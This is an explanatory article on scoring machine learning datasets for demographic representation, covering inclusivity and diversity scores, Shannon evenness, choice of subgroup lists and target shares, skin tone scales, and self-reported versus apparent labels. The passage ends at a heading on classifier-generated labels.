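# Inclusivity and diversity scores for training datasets, and the reliability of demographic labels

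## What a dataset audit of representation measures

Most machine learning models learn their task from a training dataset, which is a collection of examples such as photographs, X-rays or loan records, often with the correct answer attached to each one. When the examples come from people, the dataset may include many more people of one kind than of another. Sensitive attributes are personal characteristics, such as sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone, that can become grounds for unequal treatment. The categories of an attribute, such as "female" or "aged 61-70", are called subgroups. A dataset audit of representation checks which subgroups a dataset contains and in what proportions. The auditor works from the dataset's contents and documentation, without reference to any particular model.

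Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known dataset from 2007, is a typical one to audit. It contains 13,233 photographs from the web, showing 5,749 people, mostly celebrities and public figures. Face recognition systems eventually reached 99.8% accuracy on it. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) describes it as 77.4% male and 81.2% lighter-skinned, and warns that high accuracy on such datasets does not readily carry over to real use, where the mix of faces is different or broader.

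### Why people began to audit data as well as models

Tests of finished models raised the first concerns. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Such a test reveals a gap but not its cause. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites interviews and surveys in which Holstein and others found that many practitioners turn to the dataset first when they try to fix such a problem, though the source can be hard to identify.

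According to Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, most fairness metrics apply only to a trained model's predictions and ignore the source of a disparity. They write that measuring the data directly lets researchers check whether a method for reducing bias works, trace how bias passes from data to model, and describe the population for which a dataset is safe to use. Many projects also start from large public datasets whose origins developers often know little about, so one skewed dataset can affect many models.

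Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with datasheets, like those that list the operating characteristics and test results of electronic components. Their form asks for a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The composition section includes a question on whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, how it identifies them, and what their distributions are. They also drew a parallel with drug trials, where a lack of diversity among participants had led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some groups by age, sex and race. They do not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

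Dataset creators often leave the relevant parts of the form empty. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the documentation of public datasets section by section and found the fullest answers under uses and motivation. The sections on collection and processing were the emptiest, and composition was also poorly documented. Researchers may also overlook good documentation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets behind more than 500 articles on fair machine learning and found that many of the articles used the German Credit dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute. Existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover sex from that dataset, so these articles measured fairness between two groups whose membership was partly unknown.

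### Three claims about representation

A claim that a dataset "represents" older women can mean that it contains some, that it contains enough, or that a model trained on it will treat them fairly. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that a dataset contains a group, since a single record suffices. Finding that a group is absent is more informative than finding that it is present. JAFFE, a collection for training programs to recognise facial expressions, has 213 images of ten Japanese women, so we know without running a model trained only on JAFFE that it was trained on no images of men. Adding one photograph of a man would make it true that JAFFE contains men, but would barely change how well we could expect the model to perform.

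To judge whether a dataset contains enough of a group, an auditor has to choose a standard. It can be a target share, such as an equal share for every subgroup or the group's proportion of some population, or it can be a minimum number of records. These standards can rank datasets differently. In the figures that Merler and colleagues compiled, people over 60 make up 1.7% of IMDB-Face and 10.1% of UTKFace. But IMDB-Face has 1.7 million images and UTKFace about 24,000, so at those shares IMDB-Face has roughly 29,000 older faces and UTKFace about 2,400. It isn't obvious whether the share or the count should matter more. A model plausibly needs a certain number of examples to learn what older faces look like, but standard training reduces the average error over all records, and a group with 1.7% of the records has little weight in that average.

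A head count of the training data can't show whether a model's outputs treat groups fairly. Suppose an expression dataset is balanced by sex, with 500 photographs of women and 500 of men, but 400 of the 500 happy faces are women's. A model could learn to use signs of sex to predict "happy", and then misread angry women and happy men. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call this association between a subgroup and the answer to be learned *stereotypical bias*, and distinguish it from *representational bias*, the unequal presence of groups. The inclusivity and diversity scores address only representational bias. A model may also do worse on one group for reasons unrelated to the head count, such as poorer images or more mistakes in the answers it learned from.

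### How researchers measure a model's treatment of groups

To check the claim of fair treatment, researchers need a model, test cases with known answers, and a measure. Suppose a model flags chest X-rays that show signs of a disease, and researchers test it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 100 ill people in each group.

The *true positive rate* is the share of positive cases that the model flags. If it flags 90 of 100 ill men and 75 of 100 ill women, the rates are 90% and 75%. This difference of 15 percentage points is a performance gap, which is any difference between subgroups in a model's accuracy or error rate.

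*Equalized odds* is stricter. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it as the condition that the prediction $\hat{Y}$ be independent of the sensitive attribute $A$ once the true outcome $Y$ is given. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction this comes to

$$\Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y\} = \Pr\{\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y\}, \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

With $y=1$ the equation requires equal true positive rates, and with $y=0$ it requires equal false positive rates, the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags. Suppose the model flags 45 of the 900 healthy men (5%) and 180 of the 900 healthy women (20%). It then fails both requirements, because it misses a larger share of ill women than ill men and wrongly flags a larger share of healthy women than healthy men. It would pass with, for instance, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both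 groups.

*FairBalance* (2021) describes two common measures of how far a model falls short of equalized odds. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates. In this example, the women's rate is 15 points lower than the men's. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Subtracting men's rates from women's gives gaps of -15 and +15 points here, so the mean is zero even though the model treats the groups differently. This is presumably why *FairBalance* counts equalized odds as fully achieved only when both measures are zero.

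*Disparate impact* compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome, whether or not the decisions were correct. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. The usual threshold of 0.8 comes from American employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines behind the rule may be withdrawn. The Justice Department has accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission of breaking civil rights law by issuing guidelines that pressured employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* (2026). The commission has sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the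 White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Machine learning researchers use the ratio simply to compare rates, which doesn't depend on the law.

Equalized odds and disparate impact can give opposite answers about whether the same model is fair. If exactly those 50 men and 30 women were qualified for the job, the program made no mistakes and therefore satisfies equalized odds, but its disparate impact ratio is still 0.6. Calling a model fair has no definite meaning unless you name the measure, and a study may find that dataset scores are linked to fairness under one measure but not under another.

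### The method of Mittal and colleagues

In August 2024 the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a method for scoring datasets by themselves. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2024), in *On responsible machine learning datasets emphasizing fairness, privacy and regulatory norms*, rate a dataset on fairness, privacy and regulatory compliance, and they applied the ratings to 60 datasets of faces and chest X-rays. Their preprint, *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023), sets out the fairness part in detail. It covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age, and it comes down to three questions:

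- Which subgroups are present, out of a list fixed in advance? The answer gives the inclusivity score.
- How evenly do the records spread over the subgroups that are present? The answer gives the diversity score.
- Did the demographic labels come from the people themselves, from onlookers or from a classifier? The answer gives the label score.

The reliability of labels matters because someone auditing a million photographs counts the records labeled "female" rather than the women themselves. If a viewer or a program guessed the labels, any errors in those guesses carry over into the count.

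Mittal and colleagues also added the three questions, and the scores that answer them, to the datasheet form of Gebru and colleagues. The original form already had prompts about subpopulations, their distributions, and whether people had reported the data or someone had inferred it. The new questions and scores add a fixed scale. Datasets are hard to compare using free-text answers such as "mostly adults, some children", but they can be compared using scores on a common list of age bands, provided that they all have usable labels.

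They call the combined result a "fairness score", a name that invites the confusion of claims described above. They assume that a balanced dataset is the fairest, and call this a "simplifying assumption". They acknowledge that balance does not guarantee equal performance, and that an unequal distribution may be preferable where one group is harder for a model to process and needs more data. By their own account, then, a high score is evidence about the contents of a dataset, and its bearing on any model must be tested separately.

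### From Shannon's entropy to face datasets

The diversity score measures evenness with Shannon entropy, a formula Claude Shannon devised in the 1940s to quantify information in messages. It measures how hard it is to predict the next symbol in a message. Prediction is hardest when all symbols are equally common and easy when one symbol makes up nearly the whole message. Sherwin and Prat i Fornells (2019), in *The Introduction of Entropy and Information Methods to Ecology by Ramon Margalef*, trace how the formula reached biology. Margalef, who studied plankton, wanted a measure that included both the number of species and how common each one was. In 1957 he was the first to propose using Shannon's formula, with species in place of symbols. Used this way, it measures how hard it is to predict the species of the next organism drawn from a community.

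Entropy rises with the number of species as well as with their balance, so a community of twenty species can score higher than a perfectly even community of five. In 1966, Evelyn Pielou proposed dividing the entropy by the highest value it could take for that number of species, a correction described in *Generalizing the isothermal efficiency by using Gaussian distributions*. The result runs from 0 to 1 and reflects evenness alone. Ecologists still disagree over at least 14 rival measures of evenness.

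Merler and colleagues at IBM applied the ecologists' two ideas to face datasets. They adapted *species richness*, the number of species present, as a measure of a dataset's coverage, and evenness as a measure of its balance. They computed both Shannon's measures and an alternative pair named after Simpson for annotations of about a million photographs. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (2020) used the same scheme for another face collection, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues later catalogued 17 metrics of dataset bias, many of them from ecology. Shannon evenness remains in use, for example in *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of how bias passes from facial expression datasets to models. Mittal and colleagues combined the existing measurement of balance with a fixed list of expected subgroups and a score for the source of the labels.

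In ecology, "diversity" usually covers both richness and evenness, but the diversity score of Mittal and colleagues measures only evenness. A dataset with only two of ten age bands can therefore get the maximum diversity score if the two are equal in size. The inclusivity score has to account for the missing eight.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor who wants these scores to mean something has to make several decisions before computing anything, and the order matters.

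1. Choose the sensitive attributes that bear on the dataset's intended use, and write down the subgroup list for each before looking at the data. If the auditor took the list from the dataset's own categories, no subgroup could ever be missing.
2. Set the target shares, so that "enough" has a definite meaning.
3. Establish where the existing demographic labels came from, or choose a source for new ones.
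4. Test the labels for reliability (whether repeated labelling gives the same answer) and validity (whether the answer records what it is meant to record).
5. Count the records and compute the inclusivity and diversity scores for each attribute. Where the numbers allow, do the same for intersectional cells, which are combinations such as women aged 61-70.
6. Work out how far wrong or missing labels could shift the counts.
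7. Report the scores for each attribute, and decide whether to combine them into a single number.
8. If a model trained on the dataset is available, measure its performance gaps and compare them with the scores. This goes beyond the dataset audit proper, but no earlier step can show how the model treats anyone.

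## Choosing the attributes, the subgroups and the target shares

The first two steps of an audit happen before anyone opens the dataset, but they determine much of the result. The inclusivity score is a fraction whose denominator is the number of subgroups on the auditor's list, so a group that isn't on the list can be missing from the dataset without lowering the score. An attribute that the auditor leaves out gets no score.

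### The list of Mittal and colleagues

Mittal and colleagues use one fixed list with 28 entries.

| Attribute | Subgroups | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | male, female, other | 3 | biological sex, with "other" to leave room for error |
| Ethnicity | White/Caucasian, Black/African, Hispanic/Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, mixed-race, other | 9 | adapted from FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, with mixed-race added |
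| Skin tone | Fitzpatrick types I to VI | 6 | a dermatologists' scale |
| Age | 0-3, 4-7, 8-15 and 16-20, then five ten-year bands from 21-30 to 61-70, then 71-100 | 10 | AgeDB, a dataset of faces with ages |

Two of the four rows come from existing face datasets, which makes it easier to sort existing labels into them, but the list also inherits the choices made by those datasets' creators. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) criticise FairFace for labelling people's "physical race" from photographs with categories that refer back to the US census. The Census Bureau says that its categories reflect a social definition of race, not a biological one.

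The "other" categories are also a problem. The third sex category would group intersex people with errors in the records, and a dataset with only men and women can't score above 2/3. The "other" ethnicity category includes Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, Central Asians and many more groups, and a single record from any of them adds as much to the score as a thousand records from all of them.

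The first age band covers four years and the last covers thirty, so a dataset with some 75-year-olds isn't marked down for having nobody over 80. A dataset that includes only adults, perhaps because its creators wanted everyone to give their own consent, can cover at most seven of the ten bands.

Some attributes, such as disability and pregnancy status, are also missing entirely. Andrews and colleagues recommend collecting these where people volunteer them, and publishing only totals to protect those people. A dataset could also have perfect scores for sex and age but cover only a few places. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of the American patient groups used to train clinical algorithms. It found that 71% of the studies used patients from at least one of three states (California, Massachusetts and New York), while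 34 states contributed no patients.

No list of attributes can cover every way people differ. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a Borges story about an attempt to form a congress representing all of humanity. One delegate might stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards and people seated in armchairs, and the only congress that would satisfy everyone is the world itself. Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for choosing a variable: it may be related to what the data are meant to reveal, or it may matter socially or politically. For an audit, the first reason favours attributes that could affect a model's performance, which depend on the task. Skin tone, for example, affects how a face looks to a camera but doesn't show on an X-ray. The second reason favours attributes on which people already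 face unequal treatment, even if nobody has yet found a performance gap.

The two reasons can conflict. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) included hair type, tattoos and the lighting on each person in *FACET*, a dataset for testing vision models, but left out race. They considered race hard to see in a photograph and noted that misclassification can cause distress. An auditor who followed them would have nothing to report about ethnicity, although it is one of the attributes people most often ask about.

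### How the list changes the scores

Suppose a dataset contains White, Black, East Asian and Indian people in equal numbers. Its inclusivity score for ethnicity is 4/9, or 0.44, on the nine-group list, but it would be 4/4, or 1, if the auditor had listed only those four groups. The diversity score is 1 in both cases because it depends only on the groups present. An inclusivity score therefore means little unless the auditor publishes the list of groups with it.

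Merging categories affects both scores, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show White people, 480 East Asian, 10 Southeast Asian and 10 Indian. On the nine-group list, inclusivity is 4/9 and diversity is 0.57. If the three Asian categories are merged into one, the list has seven groups and inclusivity falls to 2/7, or 0.29. Diversity rises to the maximum of 1, because the dataset is now half White and half Asian. Mittal and colleagues multiply the two scores, and the product rises from 0.25 to 0.29. The dataset therefore scores higher on the merged list, which no longer shows that only ten of the photographs are of Indian people.

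The auditor often has no choice, because the dataset's creators have already merged the subgroups. One dataset that Mittal and colleagues scored has the single ethnic label "Asian", which could mean Southeast Asian, East Asian, Indian or all three, so its inclusivity score could be anything from 1/9 to 3/9. Picking one value without saying so would be misleading, so it is better to report the range or get finer labels. Another of their datasets has the labels "North Indian" and "South Indian". Both fall within one category, so the dataset scores 1/9 however well it covers the two groups. A list that separates them would be more useful for a product meant only for India.

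Age bands are also hard to compare when their boundaries differ. Gustafson and colleagues group ages as under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. The cutoffs at 25 and 65 each fall inside one of the ten bands above, so nobody can convert counts from one list to the other. Andrews and colleagues recommend that creators record exact ages, which an auditor can then group in any way.

Merging labels afterwards can even leave people uncounted. Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs, had five labels for people: person, man, woman, boy and girl. Annotators drew boxes only around people who fitted the most specific labels already confirmed for a photograph. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, show one picture labelled "person", "woman" and "suit", in which the woman has a box and the men in suits have none. A head count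 would miss those men even if all five labels were merged into "person". For their new annotations, they instead had annotators first box everyone as a person and then record perceived age and gender presentation.

### Ethnic categories in official statistics

Official lists of ethnic categories differ between countries, so an auditor who wants to use one still has to choose which. The US federal standard, which the Office of Management and Budget revised in March 2024, has seven categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. The 2021 census of England and Wales had 19 categories in five broad groups, with separate boxes for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people but none for Hispanic people. Brazil's 2022 census asked about "colour or race" and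 offered five answers: white, black, brown, yellow and Indigenous.

The same person can therefore belong to different categories in different countries. Someone of Pakistani descent has a separate category in England but counts as Asian in the United States. On the list of Mittal and colleagues, they could go under "Indian" or "other", and two careful auditors might well disagree about which to choose.

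Official categories also change over time. Before the 2024 revision, American statistics counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White. The census in England and Wales moved "Chinese" into the broad Asian group in 2011. Andrews and colleagues point out that different censuses ask about nationality, race, colour, language, religion, customs or tribe, and that politics often influences the definitions. They suggest asking people which regions on the United Nations' list their ancestors came from, since ancestry is more stable and less confusing. This works only if the dataset's creators can ask the people in it, which rules it out for most photographs collected from the web.

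If a model will serve one country, that country's official categories are probably the best starting point, because they allow comparison with census figures. However, the score can then no longer be compared directly with scores from elsewhere. An auditor who needs both comparisons can compute the score twice, once with the local categories and once with the common list, and publish a table that maps each local category to the common list.

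### The Fitzpatrick and Monk skin tone scales

Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to judge how skin responds to ultraviolet light. Type I "always burns and never tans", and type VI "never burns" (quoted in *Beyond Skin Tone*, 2023). According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023), the scale began with four types, and its makers later added types V and VI to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. A person's type depended on their hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as their skin.

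In dataset audits, someone usually looks at a photograph and picks one of six shades. Vemury, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues in slides that such ratings aren't Fitzpatrick types, because a true type comes from the person's own report or a doctor's examination. He adds that even true types don't reliably indicate pigmentation.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed his ten-tone scale to cover a wider range of skin tones, and Google released it in 2022. The number of tones is a compromise. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, who include Monk, argue that six categories are too coarse, while an older chart with 36 shades requires annotators to make distinctions they may not be able to see. Gustafson and colleagues chose the Monk scale for their dataset because the Fitzpatrick scale has too little variation among darker tones. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*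 surveyed 2,214 people in the United States and found that they saw the Fitzpatrick scale as less inclusive than Monk's. This is evidence of whether people feel represented by a scale, not of whether it classifies them correctly.

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, had about 1,750 volunteers rate their own skin on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, and measured its colour with a calibrated instrument. One step on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale corresponded to 14.7 units of measured lightness, and one step on the ten-tone Monk scale to 7.4. A Fitzpatrick step therefore covers about as much difference in lightness as two Monk steps, so a dataset could include all six Fitzpatrick types and still have gaps that the Monk scale would reveal.

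The Monk scale did less well on colour accuracy. Its swatches matched measured skin poorly, especially lighter skin, and Cook and colleagues note that nobody has published how Monk chose the ten colours. They propose a third scale, built from 2,517 skin measurements, which was more accurate in their own tests. Colour accuracy matters a great deal to an engineer designing a camera, but less to an auditor, who mainly needs categories that separate people consistently.

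Both scales run from light to dark and mostly ignore hue, the difference between pinker and yellower skin. *Beyond Skin Tone* therefore argues for measuring skin colour on more than one dimension. Cook and colleagues found that the largest difference in hue between any two people in their data corresponded to little more than one step on the Monk scale. A dataset could include all ten Monk tones and still lack much of the variety in human skin colour.

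The Monk scale looks like the better choice for new labels. The Fitzpatrick scale remains useful where a dataset already has Fitzpatrick labels, or where the question is about sunburn. Neither scale is a substitute for ethnicity, since people of one ethnic group can have very different skin tones. How far annotators agree when they use either scale depends on the annotators and the photographs as well as the categories.

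### Counting images or people

The scores also depend on what the auditor counts. Mittal and colleagues count samples, such as photographs, and use the number of people when the number of samples isn't available. The two counts can be very different. For example, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues released a set of 1,515 photographs of 19 people to help train annotators on the Monk scale.

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of men, with two of each of 250 men, and 500 photographs of women, with 100 of each of five women. The diversity score for sex is 1 if we count photographs, but 0.14 if we count people.

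The number of photographs shows how much weight a group has in training, but the number of people is a better guide to how varied the group's examples are. A model trained on this dataset might learn to recognise those five women very well but learn little about women in general. Near-duplicate photographs have a similar effect, and Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for them.

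A dataset can also have more people than photographs, because one photograph may show several people. The dataset of Gustafson and colleagues has 32,000 images and 50,000 people, and a photograph of a man and a woman can't be assigned to one sex. For such datasets, it makes sense to count each appearance of a person. Counting each individual once also doesn't work for age, because someone photographed at 25 and again at 65 belongs in two age bands. An auditor should report results for both photographs and individuals where the records allow it, and should avoid comparing a score based on one with a score based on the other.

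### Four kinds of target shares

Inclusivity requires only one record per group, so the auditor still has to decide how many are enough. Calling the goal a "representative" dataset doesn't settle the number. Chasalow and Levy found that the word can mean a proportionate match with a population, coverage of every group, or something typical, and they conclude that it "can rarely stand alone".

**Equal shares** are the target built into the diversity score, which reaches 1 only when all the groups present are the same size. The argument for them is that no group then has less influence on training than another. Mittal and colleagues support their assumption about balance by citing earlier experiments that found better fairness with balanced data. But the share each population gets depends on how the categories are divided. Equal shares over the nine ethnic groups give the three Asian categories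 a third of the dataset together, whereas merging them first would give them a seventh. Equal shares over the three sex categories would require a third of the records to be "other", which is hard to defend.

**Population shares** give each subgroup the same share of the dataset as it has in a chosen population. This is the natural choice for estimating averages, and it keeps errors low for the population as a whole. The auditor has to name the population and know its composition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show a sample to be representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. The choice of population can also exclude people. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Robert and Helen Lynd selected the town to be as representative as possible of American life, but they left its Black residents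 out of their results.

**Shares among expected users** match the dataset to the people a model will serve. But current users may be a poor guide. If a face-unlock feature works badly for people with dark skin, fewer of them will use it, and a dataset matched to its users will repeat the problem. Some systems also affect people who never chose to use them, such as passers-by in front of a security camera. Chasalow and Levy mention a variant from Buolamwini and Raji, who call for equal numbers from each subgroup of the user population.

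**A minimum number per group** guards against the model having too few examples of a group to learn from, but doesn't fix the groups' proportions. With a minimum of 100 records, the ten Indian faces in the earlier example would no longer be enough for the group to count as present. The right number depends on the task and the model, so the auditor has to justify it.

These targets can conflict. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 faces is for an app that checks for signs of stroke. In the app's country, 30% of people are under 25, 52% are 25 to 65, and 18% are over 65. Among the app's expected users, the shares are 1%, 19% and 80%.

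| Target | Under 25 | 25 to 65 | Over 65 | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3,333 | 3,334 | 3,333 | 1.00 |
| Population shares | 3,000 | 5,200 | 1,800 | 0.92 |
| Expected users | 100 | 1,900 | 8,000 | 0.49 |
| At least 1,000 each | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 0.58 to 1.00 |

A dataset that matches the expected users perfectly gets a diversity score of only 0.49. An auditor who chooses any target other than equal shares therefore needs another measure of how close the dataset comes. A simple one is

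$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - t_j|$$

where $p_j$ is the share of group $j$ in the dataset and $t_j$ is its target share. $D$ is the fraction of records that would have to move to a different group to meet the target. For a dataset that matches the population when the target is the expected users, it is 0.62.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested such a conflict on census data from California, where 62.2% of the people were White and 0.9% Native American. They trained models to predict income on two kinds of sample, each of about 31,000 people. One matched the population by age, sex and race, while the other overrepresented people with unusual combinations of characteristics, which gave small groups a larger share. If all nine of the census's race categories were present, the diversity scores for race are about 0.54 for the first sample and 0.83 for the second.

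When tested on other Californians, the model trained on the sample that matched the population was more accurate overall, with an average squared error about 5% lower. The model trained on the more diverse sample came closer to equalized odds between White and Native American people. It also had lower errors in 41 of 50 tests on the other states and Puerto Rico. Matching population shares therefore improved overall accuracy when the model was used on the population those shares came from, but an auditor of a public dataset can seldom assume that it will be.

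## Choosing a source for the demographic labels

Once auditors have a subgroup list and target shares, they need to know which subgroup each record belongs to. A *self-reported label* comes from the person it describes. An *apparent label* comes from someone else judging that person's appearance, usually from a photograph. A *classifier-generated label* is a model's prediction. The same person can get a different label from each source. A woman with an Indian father and an English mother might describe herself as mixed-race, while an annotator marks her as White and a classifier outputs "Hispanic". Each label would put her in a different group on Mittal and colleagues' nine-group list.

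Auditors of an existing dataset often can't choose the source of its demographic labels, because they can't contact the people in it. They still need to identify the source, since it determines what the scores describe.

### Self-reported labels

The most direct way to get a demographic label is to ask the person. For ethnicity or gender identity, their own answer is about as accurate as a label can be, because these attributes depend partly on how people see themselves. Age is more objective, and people nearly always know theirs but sometimes misstate it.

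Meta's Casual Conversations is a set of more than 45,000 videos for testing vision and audio models. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes how 3,011 paid adults in five American cities each recorded about 15 one-minute videos. The participants reported their own age and gender, but not their skin tone. Instead, eight raters looked at frames from the videos and each chose a Fitzpatrick skin type for the participant. The type with the most votes became the label, and a vote counted half if the rater was unsure.

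The dataset has no ethnicity label. Hazirbas and colleagues worried that raters' unconscious biases would make such labels inaccurate, and they considered skin tone more relevant to vision models. The worry about bias is a reason not to have raters label ethnicity, but it doesn't explain why participants couldn't have reported their own, as they did for age and gender.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in *Nature* in November 2025, has self-reported labels for more attributes. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. The journal's publisher describes it as ethically sourced and consent-based in Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025), four companies recruited the participants, who signed a consent form and earned at least the minimum wage where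 they lived.

FHIBE's participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and nationality. They also reported their natural skin tone and their skin tone as it looks in the photograph. Staff who checked the data could add their own answer if they thought the skin tone reported for the photograph was wrong. They couldn't confirm fields such as age and ancestry from a photograph, so they could only check those for systematic errors.

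Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. The total is roughly $380 per person, excluding the salaries of the 25 Sony employees who worked on the project. It covers the photographs and much more annotation than an audit needs, so the demographic labels alone would cost less. But self-reported labels do require finding the people to ask. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues add that datasets with such labels tend to contain clean images, unlike those that models process in ordinary use.

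Self-reported datasets leave out people who could not be recruited or who preferred not to answer. FHIBE excluded minors and adults who might be unable to protect themselves because of illness or disability. It also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under American sanctions and, presumably because of privacy laws, of the states of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. All the materials were in English, and participants had to get two of three questions right in a language test. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people were under-represented.

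Participants could also answer "prefer not to say" about their pronouns, disability, pregnancy and detailed ancestry. The resulting gaps are unlikely to be random, because people with the most to fear from answering have the strongest reason not to. Paying participants can also pressure them into taking part. Andrews and colleagues mention attempts to reduce racial bias in data by recruiting homeless people of colour, who may have found the money hard to refuse.

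Self-reported labels are the best choice for measuring who is in a dataset. They are also the right labels to compare with a census, because census figures are mostly self-reported. If an auditor instead compares census shares with labels based on people's appearance, the two may differ entirely because the labels were collected differently.

Both of these collections are for testing models, and their terms forbid ordinary training on them. Large training datasets mostly come from the web, where there is nobody to ask for demographic labels.

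### Apparent labels

Apparent labels are cheaper to collect than self-reported ones because an annotator can label a photograph years later without contacting the person in it. A careful project still has to train its annotators and pay several of them to label each photograph.

Gustafson and colleagues labelled the 50,000 people in their dataset this way. They trained annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, who recorded each person's perceived age group, gender presentation and skin tone. Annotators' own skin tone can affect how they see other people's, so three annotators judged each person, and each chose at least two neighbouring tones on the Monk scale. The dataset gives how many times they chose each tone instead of a single answer.

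Annotators could also say that they couldn't tell, and did so for the skin tone of 37% of the people, the age of 21% and the gender presentation of 11%. Judging by appearance, they marked only 95 people as outside the two usual gender categories. The number who would describe themselves that way may be very different.

Other projects remove the doubtful cases. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) had one person label the perceived sex and ethnicity of faces in a well-known dataset for training face detectors. The options for ethnicity were Asian, Black, Indian and White. If any face in an image was unclear or belonged to another group, such as Native Americans, the researchers dropped the whole image. The finished dataset has 16,256 images and no missing labels, but only because it excludes people who were hard to classify.

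Such a rule also removes group photographs more often than portraits. Suppose each face has a 5% chance of being unclear. The rule then removes 5% of portraits, but 40% of photographs with ten people. An audit of the remaining images is weak evidence about the original dataset, whose group photographs may show different people from its portraits.

These projects disagree about what an annotator should judge. Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone because lighting changes how dark skin looks. Barack Obama seems to have different skin tones in two of their photographs. They add that EU law protects people on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, not skin tone. Their point about lighting is good when there is only one photograph of each person, but it applies less to Casual Conversations, whose raters saw each person in several videos. The legal argument seems weaker, because an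 annotator's impression of a face is only indirect evidence of someone's ethnic origin.

### Whether appearance is the right thing to record

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the question. Self-reported labels show how models work for people with different identities, while apparent labels show how they work for people who look different. On this view, an apparent label can be the better measure when the harm depends on how someone looks. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of their race acts on what he sees, even if the tenant identifies differently, and an image model likewise has only the pixels to work from.

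Suppose a program screens video interviews, and 60% of the applicants who describe themselves as Hispanic also look Hispanic to onlookers, and none of the other applicants do. The program wrongly rejects 30% of the applicants who look Hispanic and 10% of everyone else. Labels based on appearance therefore give a gap of 20 percentage points. With self-reported labels, the program wrongly rejects 22% of Hispanic applicants and 10% of the others, a gap of 12 points. The appearance labels come closer to the cause of the gap. The self-reported labels show how often the program wrongly rejects applicants who describe themselves as Hispanic, which a regulator or a campaign group might want to know.

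The usual objection to labeling people by appearance is that appearance can't reveal identity. Andrews and colleagues object to inferring race and gender from images because doing so introduces further biases and can cause psychological harm when the inference is wrong. Even Gustafson and colleagues, who used labels based on appearance, write that nobody can determine gender from an image alone and that people's own answers are preferable where available.

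This reply doesn't refute the argument for apparent labels, because a label of *perceived* gender doesn't describe identity. The danger is that someone later drops the word "perceived". A column that starts as "looks female to three annotators" easily becomes "female" in a table, and then "women" in the summary of an audit.

A harder problem is that the argument about the landlord depends on how landlords see tenants, while the labels record how annotators see photographs. An annotator in Kenya and a landlord in Belgium may sort the same faces differently. Some failures also have physical causes unrelated to perception or identity. If a camera exposes dark skin badly, the cause is how much light the skin reflects, and apparent skin tone is only a rough substitute for measuring that.

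For photographs, apparent skin tone as judged by several annotators seems a reasonable choice. It is better for people to report their own ethnicity and gender where possible. An auditor who has only annotators' labels for ethnicity or gender should report who the annotators were and describe the result as the mix of people as those annotators perceived it.

### Classifier-generated labels

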